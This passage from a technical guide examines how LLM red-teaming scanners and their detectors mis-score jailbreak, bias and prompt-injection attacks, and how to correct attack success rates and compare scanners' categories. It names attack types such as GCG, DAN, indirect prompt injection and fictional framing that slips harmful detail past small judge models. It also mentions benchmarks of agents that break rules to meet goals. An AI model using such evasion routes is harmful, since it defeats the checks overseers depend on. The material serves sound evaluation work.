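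Instructing the model to avoid stereotypical portrayals reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not. Results for the bare model may therefore not carry over to the finished application, so a team should test the application with its own system prompt.

### A 2025 study of attacks that elicit bias

Many tests with "bias" in their name ask whether a target will state a prejudice on request. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, created 600 prompts of this kind, 200 each for race, gender and religion, and used 100 of each type for evaluation. They tested ten models with and without three kinds of attack. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was biased. Here are the rates for five of the models, all now old:

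| Model | Race: no attack → highest under attack | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% → 3% | 7% → 14% | 0% → 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3% → 10% | 14% → 21% | 0% → 7% |
| LLaMA-2 7B Chat | 4% → 11% | 18% → 26% | 11% → 21% |
| Vicuna 7B | 33% → 52% | 40% → 63% | 42% → 69% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 55% → 88% | 58% → 83% | 63% → 90% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are generally more vulnerable to gender bias than to the other two types. But each type had its own prompts, and the gender prompts may have been milder or harder to recognise as objectionable. They also report that larger models are often more biased, though some of the differences are small. For example, the rate for race without an attack was 4% for the smaller LLaMA-2 model and 6% for the larger one, a difference of about two prompts.

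The choice of detector had a far larger effect. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge whether answers were biased, and separately counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. When no attack was used, Mistral 7B failed on 98% of the race prompts by the refusal-phrase measure, but GPT-4 judged only 29% of its answers biased. Many of the rest may have corrected the question's premise without refusing to answer.

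Nine human annotators also checked answers from three models. Their average rates did not differ significantly from GPT-4's, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-4 is a comparable judge. This evidence is weak, because averages can be similar even when individual rates differ widely. For Vicuna under one attack, GPT-4 judged 69% of the answers on religion biased and the annotators only 45%. The comparison's rows for LLaMA-2 13B also repeat GPT-4's scores for the 7B model, so it isn't clear which model's answers the annotators read.

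Zhao and colleagues include measurable disparities in a model's outputs in their definition of bias, but their detectors judge each answer separately. The study therefore measures how often a target model produces prejudiced content, which is closer to a test for hate speech than to the loan example. A target could score 0% on all 600 prompts and still approve fewer loans for one group.

### Dialect, reclaimed terms and implied hate

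Critics often object that toxicity classifiers mistake the ordinary speech of some groups for abuse. AVID's *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4* says that moderation models tend to flag even harmless speech about marginalised groups. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman gave one reason in a 2023 interview with Tech Brew: people online harass certain groups so often that words for those groups frequently appear in toxic comments. A classifier trained on such comments can learn to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity. Dialect and reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem, because a word that is abusive from an outsider may be friendly within the group.

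These errors can also distort a test of the target. If a target replies in the user's dialect and the classifier penalises that dialect, the target will appear more toxic towards those users. The tester can check for this with a paired test of the classifier. The tester takes 200 harmless sentences, has speakers write each one in two dialects, and compares how often the classifier flags each version. If it flags 4 in one dialect and 20 in the other, the tester should replace the classifier or have people review what it flags. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce the false alarms, but it would also let more real abuse through.

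The target model may also react to dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone. A paired test that varies only names would miss this bias.

Teams that use Perspective will soon need a new classifier, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. The new classifier's scores won't be directly comparable with Perspective's, but a team can track progress by saving its model's old answers and rescoring them with the new classifier.

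Word lists reliably find known slurs but miss hate that uses ordinary words, such as a polite paragraph arguing that people of a certain religion can never be loyal citizens. Testers usually address this by having a language model judge the meaning of the answer. This helps, but Giskard warns that its judge misses harm that is phrased indirectly and over-flags answers that merely discuss a sensitive topic. OpenAI likewise notes that its moderation model can flag a refusal for mentioning the harmful content.

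Judges may also be less sensitive to some kinds of prejudice than others. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models to rate the same associations that the human panel had rated. The ratings broadly agreed, but the models slightly underestimated the harm of stereotypes about religion, age, income, education and immigration status, and slightly overestimated it for gender. The average differences were at most about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so they would mainly affect borderline answers. All the model families showed a similar pattern, so adding a second judge from another company may not correct it. The money is better spent on having people read a sample of the answers that passed, with extra answers from the categories that the models underestimate.

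## Checking that each category is scored correctly

A failure rate of 0% in a category can mean that the target never failed or that the detector missed every failure. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) describes a clear case of a detector missing every failure. Eight language models sorted the same 900 answers from one target into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The reference model labelled 128 answers as compliant. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough for testers to run on their own hardware, agreed with the reference model on 78.0% of the answers but labelled none as compliant. Most of the answers were refusals, so labelling every answer a refusal would have matched the reference model 71.6% of the time.

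A category is tested only if the scanner's detector recognises a failure when one occurs. With Llama 3.1 8B as its detector, a scanner would have reported an attack success rate of 0% in every category, however many probes it ran. Brokman and colleagues similarly propose that a scanner should not qualify for a set of vulnerabilities if its detector falls below some accuracy on that set, even if the scanner has the prompts. The principle is sound, but the threshold should apply to the share of successful attacks that the detector finds, because a detector that finds none can still be 78% accurate.

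### Hand labels for four scanners

To measure detector errors, Brokman and colleagues labelled 1,045 answers by hand and compared their labels with the results from garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval. They identified each attack's goal, then decided whether the answer achieved it. All four tools made notable errors. In the worst case, garak's detectors misclassified 37% of successful attacks. PyRIT's detectors, which are language models, were the most reliable.

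The study used tool versions from the second half of 2024 and models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Garak has changed a great deal since then, so the 37% shows how large detector errors can get but is weak evidence of garak's current error rate.

Nine of the 40 error margins in the study's November 2024 version are below 1%, and one is 0.01%. These are too small to be shares of the labelled answers. For one group of garak attacks, the researchers labelled 60 answers, so a single mistake would be 1.7%. The figures may be proportions with a percent sign added, in which case 0.12% would mean 12%. The study appeared at an IEEE/ACM workshop in 2025, so the figures are worth checking against the latest version before use.

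The error rates also depend on which probes the answers came from. For one of the study's broad attack groups, the garak labels came from two modules, goodside and misleading. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) later measured the accuracy of garak's default detectors for each module and found 85.3% for goodside and 2.0% for misleading. An equal mix of the two would give about 44%, far from the accuracy for either module.

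Erez and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu like Brokman's team, ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three targets. They scored the same answers with garak's default detectors and with a general language model. The two methods disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 categories, and on more than half of answers in six of those. A third model supplied reference verdicts for the 22 categories. Garak's detectors matched these verdicts 72% of the time, and the general model matched them 89% of the time. One of the researchers also labelled 200 answers and agreed with the third model on 93% of them.

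Replacing 17 of Garak's detectors with a language model gave an overall accuracy of 89.9%, slightly higher than the 89.3% from replacing all of them. Garak's own detectors were more accurate than the language model in four of the 22 categories, including one that checks whether a model reproduces known text. Replacing every detector added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, while replacing only the few worst added about $0.15 and raised overall accuracy to 81.9%.

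### Kinds of detector error

Brokman and colleagues describe several scoring mistakes. In one, a string-matching detector treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, but the word appeared in a statement that the target was willing to produce unethical content. In another, garak's detector searched for a name followed by a colon. The target adopted the role but wrote the name without the colon, so the detector marked the answer as a pass.

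Language models made different mistakes. One target's answer contained both a refusal and a harmful reply. The judging model identified the harmful information but scored the answer as safe because it treated any refusal as sufficient. In a Giskard test, the mistake came earlier, when a model wrote the requirements. It included a made-up requirement that the application offer users a way to report problems, although the description said that the application worked without external mechanisms. The target properly refused a harmful request, but the detector marked the response as a failure because it didn't offer the reporting feature.

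The first three errors hide successful attacks, and the last counts a failed attack as successful. They also need different repairs. A developer can quickly fix a missing colon, but a misapplied instruction may affect a whole class of answers. Bin Safi found such a case in tests that asked for harmful content inside a fictional frame. The instructions defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction without harmful detail. Of 26 answers in this frame that the reference judged compliant, Llama 3.1 8B and another small model identified none, while a larger one identified all 26. The small models apparently classified the answers by their fictional frame, despite the harmful detail. Their scores would have made fictional framing look harmless in a report grouped by technique.

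### What happens when ambiguous answers are left out

Brokman and colleagues labelled only answers that had clearly succeeded or failed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably makes the detectors look better than they are in a real scan, where they also have to score unclear answers. Bin Safi's human annotators agreed with less than half of the "evasive" labels in the reference, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in answers between clear success and clear failure.

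Suppose a scan produces 800 clear answers and 200 ambiguous ones, and the detector gets 10% of the clear answers and 40% of the ambiguous ones wrong. Its error rate over the whole scan is (80 + 80) ÷ 1,000, or 16%. If it were measured on a labelled set without the ambiguous answers, its error rate would be 10%.

The 40% figure is valid only if ambiguous answers have a right verdict, and some may not. A tester can keep them as a third group and calculate the attack success rate twice, first counting none of them as successes and then counting all of them. If people find 150 clear successes and 60 ambiguous answers among 1,000, the two rates are 15% and 21%. A wide gap usually means that the category needs a better definition of failure rather than more labelling.

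### Correcting a reported rate

If a tester knows how often a detector errs in each direction, simple arithmetic can correct the attack success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It needs two figures, both measured against human labels. Sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it passes. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

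observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take an observed rate of 20% and a detector that misses 37% of successful attacks, as in the worst case above, so that its sensitivity is 63%. Assume that it judges 95% of failed attacks correctly. Then

true rate = (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.63 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 26%

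In a scan with 1,000 answers, about 259 attacks would have succeeded. The detector would flag 163 of them and 37 of the 741 failed attacks, for the total of 200 in the report.

The assumed specificity of 95% matters as much as the measured 63%. With a specificity of 90%, the same calculation gives 19%, which would mean the reported rate was slightly too high. Failed attacks usually far outnumber successful ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can cancel out many misses. A tester can't determine from a single accuracy figure whether to correct the reported rate up or down.

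Correction can also change the order of two categories. In this invented example, the detector for malicious code is much better than the one for hate speech:

| Category | Observed rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 20% | 63% | 95% | 26% |
| Malicious code | 24% | 95% | 95% | 21% |

A team that went by the observed rates would work on malicious code first, although the target fails more often on hate speech.

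The corrected rate is only as reliable as the labels behind it. If the 63% came from 100 successful attacks, its 95% interval runs from 53% to 72%, and the corrected rate for hate speech could be anywhere from 22% to 31%, before counting other uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. A detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 55% each needs replacing, because the denominator is 0.10 and a change of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten. The formula can also give a negative rate, for example when the observed rate is 3% and the expected false-alarm rate is 5%. A tester can report that as zero but should also check whether the specificity is right for this target.

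False alarms have a larger effect on hit@k, garak's measure of whether at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time, a prompt that never works still has a 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% chance of at least one hit in five attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that detector errors produced much of the apparent success of an attack that can try thousands of variations of one request. Before reporting hit@k, a tester should have someone read the hits on prompts that succeeded only once.

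### garak's detector quality metrics

Garak now publishes error measurements for some of its detectors. According to its *Detector Quality Metrics*, garak compares verdicts with labelled answers and calculates three figures:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all answers that show the failure

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Garak ranks detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall (also called sensitivity), and sorts them into five tiers, from "critical" (0.2 or less) to "excellent" (above 0.8). When a detector has at least 50 labelled answers, Garak also gives a confidence interval for F1, computed by resampling those answers 10,000 times. People label some of the answers and language models label the rest, so a detector could score well by making the same mistakes as the labelling models. Some detectors have no scores yet.

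The tier is a poor guide to whether a category is tested. The detector in the worked example has a sensitivity of 63%, which gives an F1 of about 0.71 when 26% of attacks succeed. Garak would rate it "good", although it misses more than a third of successful attacks. F1 also depends on how common successful attacks are in the labelled set. If only 5% succeeded, the same detector would have an F1 of 0.49 and be rated "moderate", because more of its flags would be false alarms. For a safety test, recall (sensitivity) is the figure to read first. The headline metrics omit specificity, but garak's file also lists recall for passes, which is the same thing.

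These measurements also affect the confidence intervals that garak puts around attack success rates. The calculation treats an unmeasured detector as perfect, so the intervals may look more precise for detectors that nobody has checked.

### JailMeter

Newer detectors are designed to avoid some of these errors by changing what the judging model reads. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) splits each answer into small pieces and uses a language model to pick out those that bear on the original harmful question. Two further steps check whether the selection is relevant and concise, and send it back for revision if necessary. A final step judges only the selected evidence. This should help with answers in which a story, a program or a string of disclaimers surrounds the harmful part. An attack counts as successful only if the answer completely fulfills the harmful intent.

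For their test set, they put 60 harmful questions through 11 jailbreak methods and sent the results to GPT-4o mini. They removed answers with stock refusal phrases because most detectors handle those easily, then labelled 330 of the rest. Three annotators labelled 100 of these independently and agreed closely. The researchers compared JailMeter with eight existing methods, among them those of HarmBench and two other jailbreak benchmarks, StrongREJECT and JailbreakRadar:

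| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% |
| JailMeter, smaller version | 95.15% | 88.00% | 90.41% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% |
| HarmBench, with a general model | 79.70% | 52.68% | 80.82% |
| Refusal keywords, then Llama Guard | 77.88% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% |

The percentages imply that 73 of the 330 attacks succeeded. A detector that never flags anything would be right on the other 257, or 77.88%, the same score as the method that uses Llama Guard. StrongREJECT is slightly more accurate than HarmBench but finds about a quarter of the successful attacks, compared with four-fifths for HarmBench.

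JailMeter found 69 of the 73 successes and raised five false alarms. This is a strong result, though with so few successes the interval for its recall runs from about 87% to 98%. The labels also follow JailMeter's own definition of success. For most harmful tasks, HarmBench counts a clear attempt as a success, so some of its false alarms here would be correct under its own rules. All the answers came from GPT-4o mini, which JailMeter also runs on, so accuracy on other models' answers could differ.

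JailMeter's results depended heavily on the judging model. With a small open model in place of GPT-4o mini, recall fell to 6.85%. With the more capable GPT-4o, accuracy fell to 91.21%. The full method needs about ten model calls and 54 seconds per answer, which is a lot for a scan with thousands of answers. The smaller version, which Huang and colleagues trained on JailMeter's verdicts, needs one call and 19 seconds. A scanner could run the smaller version on every answer, or use the full method only when two detectors that need less computation disagree.

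### A procedure for checking a detector

The easiest check requires no labelling. Bin Safi recommends counting how often a detector gives each verdict and comparing the counts with another detector's on the same answers. If one detector finds 90 successes in a category and the other finds none, someone should read those 90 answers before anybody reports a score. If both find none, the tester can give the detector a few answers that clearly show the failure and check whether it flags them.

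To measure the errors, the tester draws a sample from each category, spread across its probes and techniques, and takes flagged and passed answers separately. A purely random sample would contain few successes. Suppose a category has 1,000 answers, of which the detector flagged 200:

| Verdict | Answers in the scan | Answers labelled | Successful attacks among them | Estimate for the whole scan |
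|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 82 | 164 |
| Passed | 800 | 100 | 12 | 96 |

In the worked correction, an estimated 260 attacks succeeded, or 26%. The detector flagged 164 of them, a sensitivity of 63%, and did not flag 704 of the 740 failed attacks, a specificity of 95%. The weighting is easy to forget, and without it the sensitivity would appear to be 82/94, or 87%.

Labelling only the flagged answers would move the estimate further from the true rate, because the tester would remove the false alarms, lowering the rate from 20% to 16.4%, without adding the missed attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects success rates in this way. People labelled only answers that a detector had already flagged, because most of the others were expected to be obvious refusals. This saves a lot of work but leaves misses uncounted. In the example, more labels would also help most among the passed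 answers, since 12 successes in 100 are compatible with anything from 56 to 158 missed attacks in the scan.

Two people should label each answer independently, without seeing the detector's verdict. Their raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common, so testers usually report Cohen's kappa as well:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

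Suppose two scorers agree on 92% of answers. If each calls 47% of the answers successes, they would agree on about 50% by chance, and κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.84. If each calls only 5% successes, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and κ falls to 0.16. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of annotators reached a κ of 0.80 and 0.70 on two small samples, so even people with written guidelines disagree on a fair number of answers.

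Low agreement is a reason to rewrite the category's definition before blaming the detector. Bin Safi wrote a rule for classifying answers that explain how to prevent a harm when the user asked how to cause it. This one rule raised agreement among three judging models on disputed answers from 49% to 74%. PyRIT settles remaining disputes by a majority vote of its human raters, which requires a third rater when two disagree. The tester should report how many answers needed a third vote.

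The tester can then correct the category's rate and report it beside the observed rate, with the number of labels used for the correction. For the scan that supplied the labels, the weighted estimate is already the corrected rate. The formula is useful for later scans, as long as the detector's error rates have not changed.

That condition often fails. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four detectors on answers to HarmBench requests from four target models under five attacks. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the target and the subject, and was often close to chance. A new target may write longer answers, add more disclaimers or refuse in unfamiliar words, so the tester should label a fresh sample whenever the target changes. The tester should also label one when the detector changes, even if the new detector looks like an upgrade. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to run StrongREJECT's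 method, the method's recall fell to zero, although GPT-5.1 was the most capable of the four models they tried with it.

PyRIT automates part of this record-keeping. Its developers collected several hundred answers with human grades to evaluate its detectors (Song, 2026, *Scoring Scorers*). They store each detector's results under an identifier for its exact configuration, including its instructions, model and temperature (how random the model's output is). An evaluation runs again if the labelled data or the definition of a harm has changed. PyRIT then prints the stored accuracy next to the results of a scan. But that accuracy was measured on PyRIT's own set of answers, so a team still needs to label some answers from its own target.

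## Matching the categories of different scanners

Even with reliable detectors, two scanners' results may be hard to compare because their categories differ. One scanner may have a single category for leaked data where another has three, and both may use "prompt injection" for different sets of tests. Comparing the results requires a crosswalk, a table that matches one scanner's categories to the other's. A team might build a crosswalk to choose between scanners, or to see what a second scanner would add to the one it already runs.

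### Building a crosswalk

It is safer to match individual probes than category names. The work has six steps:

1. List every probe in each scanner, with the scanner's version, the number of prompts and whether the probe runs by default.
2. Read the prompts and the detector, then write down each probe's technique and intent. A plain request has no technique.
3. Choose the common scheme and write rules for close cases.
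4. Have two people assign every probe to the scheme independently.
5. Report how often they disagreed and where, then settle the disagreements.
6. Keep a list of probes that fit nowhere.

If one scanner's own list serves as the common scheme, that scanner will have a test in every category and the others will seem to have gaps. A grid of techniques and intents is fairer, as long as someone draws it up before checking which scanner fills which cell. Few matches will be exact, so each row should also record whether the two categories are equivalent, one contains the other, or they only overlap.

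Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted attacks from 932 research papers into a grid of four attacker goals and six techniques. Two annotators chose the same cell for 99 of 115 attacks, or 86.1%. At that rate, two people coding 190 probes would disagree on about 26. Techniques seem harder to classify than goals. When a second language model reclassified 200 of the attacks, it assigned the same goal as the first model to 94.5% of them but the same cell to only 80.5%.

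Reviewing a finished crosswalk is a different check from having a second coder fill it in independently. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, recorded which of ten risks each of 45 benchmarks and related resources covers. One author filled in all 450 cells, then three language models reviewed them and suggested no change to 99.1%. The researchers warn that this figure probably overstates reliability, because the models could see the existing answers and may have tended to accept them.

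People building a crosswalk between scanners' categories can easily skip listing the unmatched probes, because any probe can go in a catch-all category. In Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, 60 of the 507 narrowest categories each hold at least ten distinct attacks, and one for altered images holds 126. Two probes placed in a category like that are recorded as a match even though nobody has found that they test the same thing.

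### Five groups for four scanners

Brokman and colleagues needed a crosswalk to compare garak, CyberSecEval, PyRIT and Giskard in late 2024. They put about 35 partly overlapping attack types into five groups. The number of prompts in each group was:

| Group | garak | CyberSecEval | PyRIT | Giskard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 802 | 251 | 310 | 90 | 1,453 |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | – | – | 100 | 2,952 |
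| Code generation | 252 | 757 | – | – | 1,009 |
| Gradient-based | 41 | – | – | – | 41 |
| Multi-turn | – | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| Total | 3,947 | 1,008 | 330 | 190 | 5,475 |

Gradient-based attacks are machine-optimised text, found with a calculation on a model's internals.

garak comes first on both breadth and volume, with tests in four of the five groups and almost four times as many prompts as CyberSecEval. But 72% of its prompts (2,852 of 3,947) are in one group. Outside that group garak has 1,095 prompts, only slightly more than CyberSecEval's 1,008.

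The other three scanners cover two groups each, although CyberSecEval has more than five times as many prompts as Giskard. Giskard covers more attack types, with eight in the study's detailed list compared with four for CyberSecEval. Someone who wants many tests of code would prefer CyberSecEval, while someone who wants a first look at many kinds of failure would prefer Giskard.

The number of tests also depends partly on settings. Giskard uses a language model to write many of its prompts, and Brokman and colleagues kept the default number, which users can change. They also had to assemble some of the Giskard and PyRIT attacks themselves from the tools' instructions. The 20 multi-turn tests are conversations of several messages each, so they involve more testing than 20 single prompts.

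Even the number of groups depends on which attacks the researchers excluded. They left out those that need a person's help, including a gradient-based attack that their overview lists among PyRIT's semi-automatic options. If it were included, PyRIT would have tests in three groups.

### What the five groups contain

Brokman and colleagues describe "context and continuation" attacks as exploiting a model's biases about ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion. This description fits Giskard's stereotype test and garak's continuation probes, which give the target part of a slur to complete. But the group also contains Giskard's tests for information disclosure, implausible answers, harmful content, output formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's leading questions). The description doesn't fit the formatting test, since a badly formatted table is not evidence of bias.

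Similar tests also ended up in different groups. garak's Do-Not-Answer probes, which are mostly plain harmful requests, are under jailbreak, while Giskard's harmful-content test is under context and continuation. The study puts Giskard's control-character test in one group in the main table and another in the appendix. The "multi-turn" group is named for the form of a conversation, so it overlaps with the others. One of the study's examples, a "multi-turn jailbreak", could go in two groups.

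The hand-labelled answers are also grouped confusingly. For garak's code-generation group, the researchers labelled answers to malware prompts and to toxicity prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, although toxic text is not code. NVIDIA now lists both modules under harmful content, which would be a reasonable category for them. The labels for the context and continuation group came from the goodside and misleading modules, which are not in the study's list for that group either.

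Recording technique and intent separately avoids many of these problems. Judging by the study's descriptions, seven of the attack types could be coded like this:

| Attack type | Group in the study | Technique | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak: Do-Not-Answer | Jailbreak | None | Several kinds of harmful request |
| garak: continuation | Context and continuation | Text to complete | Slurs |
| Giskard: harmful content | Context and continuation | Varies by prompt | Harmful content suited to the application |
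| Giskard: information disclosure | Context and continuation | Varies by prompt | Personal or confidential data |
| Giskard: output formatting | Context and continuation | None | Wrongly formatted answers |
| CyberSecEval: auto-complete | Code generation | Code to complete | Insecure code |
| PyRIT: multi-turn | Multi-turn | Several turns | Chosen by the user |

The two tests for harmful requests are now close together. PyRIT's multi-turn attack can match any intent, so a crosswalk should list it as a technique and assign it a category only once the user picks a goal. Output formatting probably belongs on the list of unmatched tests, at least if the common scheme covers only safety and security.

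Brokman and colleagues acknowledge that their groups lose detail but call them essential for comparing the tools. Their argument is reasonable, because a table of all 35 separate types would have many rows with only one scanner and nothing to compare it with. In the jailbreak group, by contrast, all four scanners have tests.

Grouping the categories may lead readers to draw conclusions the groups cannot support. In the study's list, only Giskard's share of the context-and-continuation group includes a test for information disclosure, but a team worried about leaked data might choose garak because it has 2,852 prompts in that group to Giskard's 100. Success rates are also hard to compare. Against GPT-4o, garak's attacks in this group succeeded 11% of the time and Giskard's 26%, but garak's test mostly one kind of failure, while Giskard's test a mixture of six. Publishing the finer coding alongside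 the five groups would let readers check such conclusions.

### One attack under 29 names

Searching for matching names will miss most equivalent tests. Iyer and colleagues found that one well-known attack, GCG, appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and another, AutoDAN, under 11 names in 259. Merging spellings, aliases and duplicates reduced 6,366 mentions of attacks to 2,521 distinct attacks.

They then had to place those attacks in their taxonomy. They could match only 2.1% by exact name and another 2.7% by similar spelling, so they used a language model to classify the remaining 95.2% by meaning. The low match rates are partly to be expected, since a new attack rarely shares its category's name. Scanner probes are hard to match by name too, though, because many are named after research papers or datasets.

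Merging too much is as bad as merging too little. Iyer and colleagues made more than 50 clusters of names by hand and wrote rules to stop a category from absorbing one of its members. "Gradient-based attack" and GCG are easy to confuse because GCG is the best-known attack of that kind. A careless search could also merge AutoDAN, an automatic method for producing prompts, with DAN, a role-play prompt that people wrote by hand.

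Another of their rules separates a method from its output. GCG is a search procedure that produces a string of characters to add to a request. One scanner might run the search against the target, while another sends strings found earlier on a different model. Both could call the probe GCG, but only the first adapts to the target, so a crosswalk should record whether each scanner runs the search or sends existing strings.

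### The current catalogues side by side

Scanners have changed a great deal since the 2024 comparison, and newer tools test more than the model's answers. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. It tests AI agents (models that can use tools and take actions) and the servers and add-on software around them. Its makers divide the possible attacks into four layers: infrastructure, tools and protocols, agent behaviour, and the model itself.

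| Tool | What there is to count | Main headings or parts |
|---|---|---|
| garak 0.18.0 | More than 190 probes | Jailbreaks; prompt injection; data leakage; harmful content; misinformation and hallucination; attacks on downstream systems; agents and multimodal |
| Giskard | 53 probes in 11 categories | Harmful content (17 probes); prompt injection (12); excessive agency (6); data privacy exfiltration (4); hallucination (4); six others (10) |
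| PyRIT | Parts that users combine | Prompt collections; converters; attacks; scorers |
| promptfoo | Test cases that users configure | Depends on the configuration |
| AI-Infra-Guard, agent layer | Four risk families | Data leakage; tool abuse; indirect injection; authorisation bypass |
| AI-Infra-Guard, model layer | 26 or more attack operators and 16 datasets | More than a dozen harms, such as bias, toxicity and misinformation |

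The scanners' totals count different things. A garak probe can contain one prompt or thousands, so having 190 probes to Giskard's 53 does not make garak more than three times as broad. AI-Infra-Guard has about 70 ways of encoding or disguising text, which one person might count as 70 techniques and another as one. Two general collections account for 74% of the about 7,248 prompts in its 16 datasets, which is close to the concentration in garak's 2024 prompts.

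PyRIT fits a grid of techniques and intents fairly well. Its prompt collections mostly supply the intents, while its converters and attacks supply the techniques, so the cells that get tested depend on what the user combines. promptfoo's tests also have to be categorized from the user's own configuration. The company keeps a separate database of attack research. According to Iyer and colleagues, it groups attacks into injection, jailbreak, extraction, denial of service, poisoning, prompt leaking and side channels. Because these categories describe published research, they would be a poor substitute for the list of tests in a particular scan.

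AI-Infra-Guard's model layer is the easiest to classify, because users choose the harm, the attack and the method of judging success separately. Its jailbreak tests build on DeepTeam, another open-source scanner, so a team that runs both should check for shared attacks before treating agreement between the two scanners as independent evidence.

Leaked information is a good example of how the categories match. Judging by the names and descriptions, a crosswalk for three of the tools could begin like this:

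| What leaks | garak | Giskard | AI-Infra-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt or internal settings | Data leakage | Internal information exposure | Data leakage; prompt leakage |
| Personal or confidential data | Data leakage | Data privacy exfiltration | Data leakage; personal-data leakage |
| Text from the model's training data | Data leakage | Training data extraction | No heading of its own |

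garak's one heading covers three of Giskard's, so a closer match means going down to garak's individual modules, which include one for extracting system prompts. The blank in the last column does not prove that AI-Infra-Guard has no such test, only that someone would have to look for it in the prompts.

Other headings are less similar than they look. garak's "misinformation and hallucination" category includes tests of whether a target invents software packages when the user wants a correct answer. AI-Infra-Guard's misinformation dataset is part of a collection of harmful prompts, so it probably consists of requests to write false claims. A target that refuses every such request could still invent packages.

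Yang and colleagues, who made AI-Infra-Guard, compare it with other scanners by layer and capability. PyRIT and promptfoo get identical results in all nine columns, so the comparison doesn't help in choosing between them. garak differs from those two only in getting partial credit for agents and for multi-turn jailbreaks. AI-Infra-Guard is the only tool with full marks in every column, but its makers chose the columns. A comparison based on Giskard's 11 categories would include damage to a brand's reputation, which none of AI-Infra-Guard's main headings covers.

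A crosswalk also needs a date, because scanners change. In 2024, Brokman and colleagues recorded no multi-turn tests for garak, but by mid-2026 it partly supported them. Giskard has also replaced the scan they tested. Their table is therefore out of date for choosing between these scanners today.

### Suites in the same category can rank models differently

Two sets of tests with matching categories cover the same subject, but they may still rank models differently on safety. To check this for agents, Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet a performance goal. AgentDojo and InjecAgent share a risk category, indirect prompt injection, in which the attack reaches the agent through material it reads.

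They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement and 1 when they are identical. For m benchmarks and n models,

W = 12S ÷ (m²(n³ − n))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total of ranks across the benchmarks and the average total. Four random rankings would give a W of 0.25 on average. Li and colleagues report 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, and conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a judgement about safety.

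That conclusion needs some caution. Ten of the 12 models had an attack success rate of 0% on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them at all. The AgentDojo scores are a bigger worry, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all have attack success rates of 100%. Other results make this hard to believe:

- Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark that the researchers appear to have used, lists rates of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both much older models.
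- *On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives six newer models rates of 0% to 2.2% on AgentDojo's usual type of attack.
- *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found a wide gap between two of the three models on one part of another suite, with 58% to 59% for GPT-5.4 and 9.5% to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The attack success rates in this column may be inverted. Li and colleagues calculated them as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which Inspect Evals describes both as whether the agent avoided the attack and as the attack success rate. If the second description is correct, the subtraction gives the rate at which attacks failed. The researchers defend the 100% scores by noting that AgentDojo's separate work settings rank the models similarly, but the rankings would agree just as well if the scores in every setting were inverted.

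The study's main result depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo column. W, recalculated from the study's rounded scores, is about 0.15 with the column as printed and 0.45 with it reversed. Correcting for tied ranks raises these to 0.19 and 0.56. If the column is reversed, the four benchmarks agree moderately well, and Grok 4.20 changes from the safest model on AgentDojo to the least safe.

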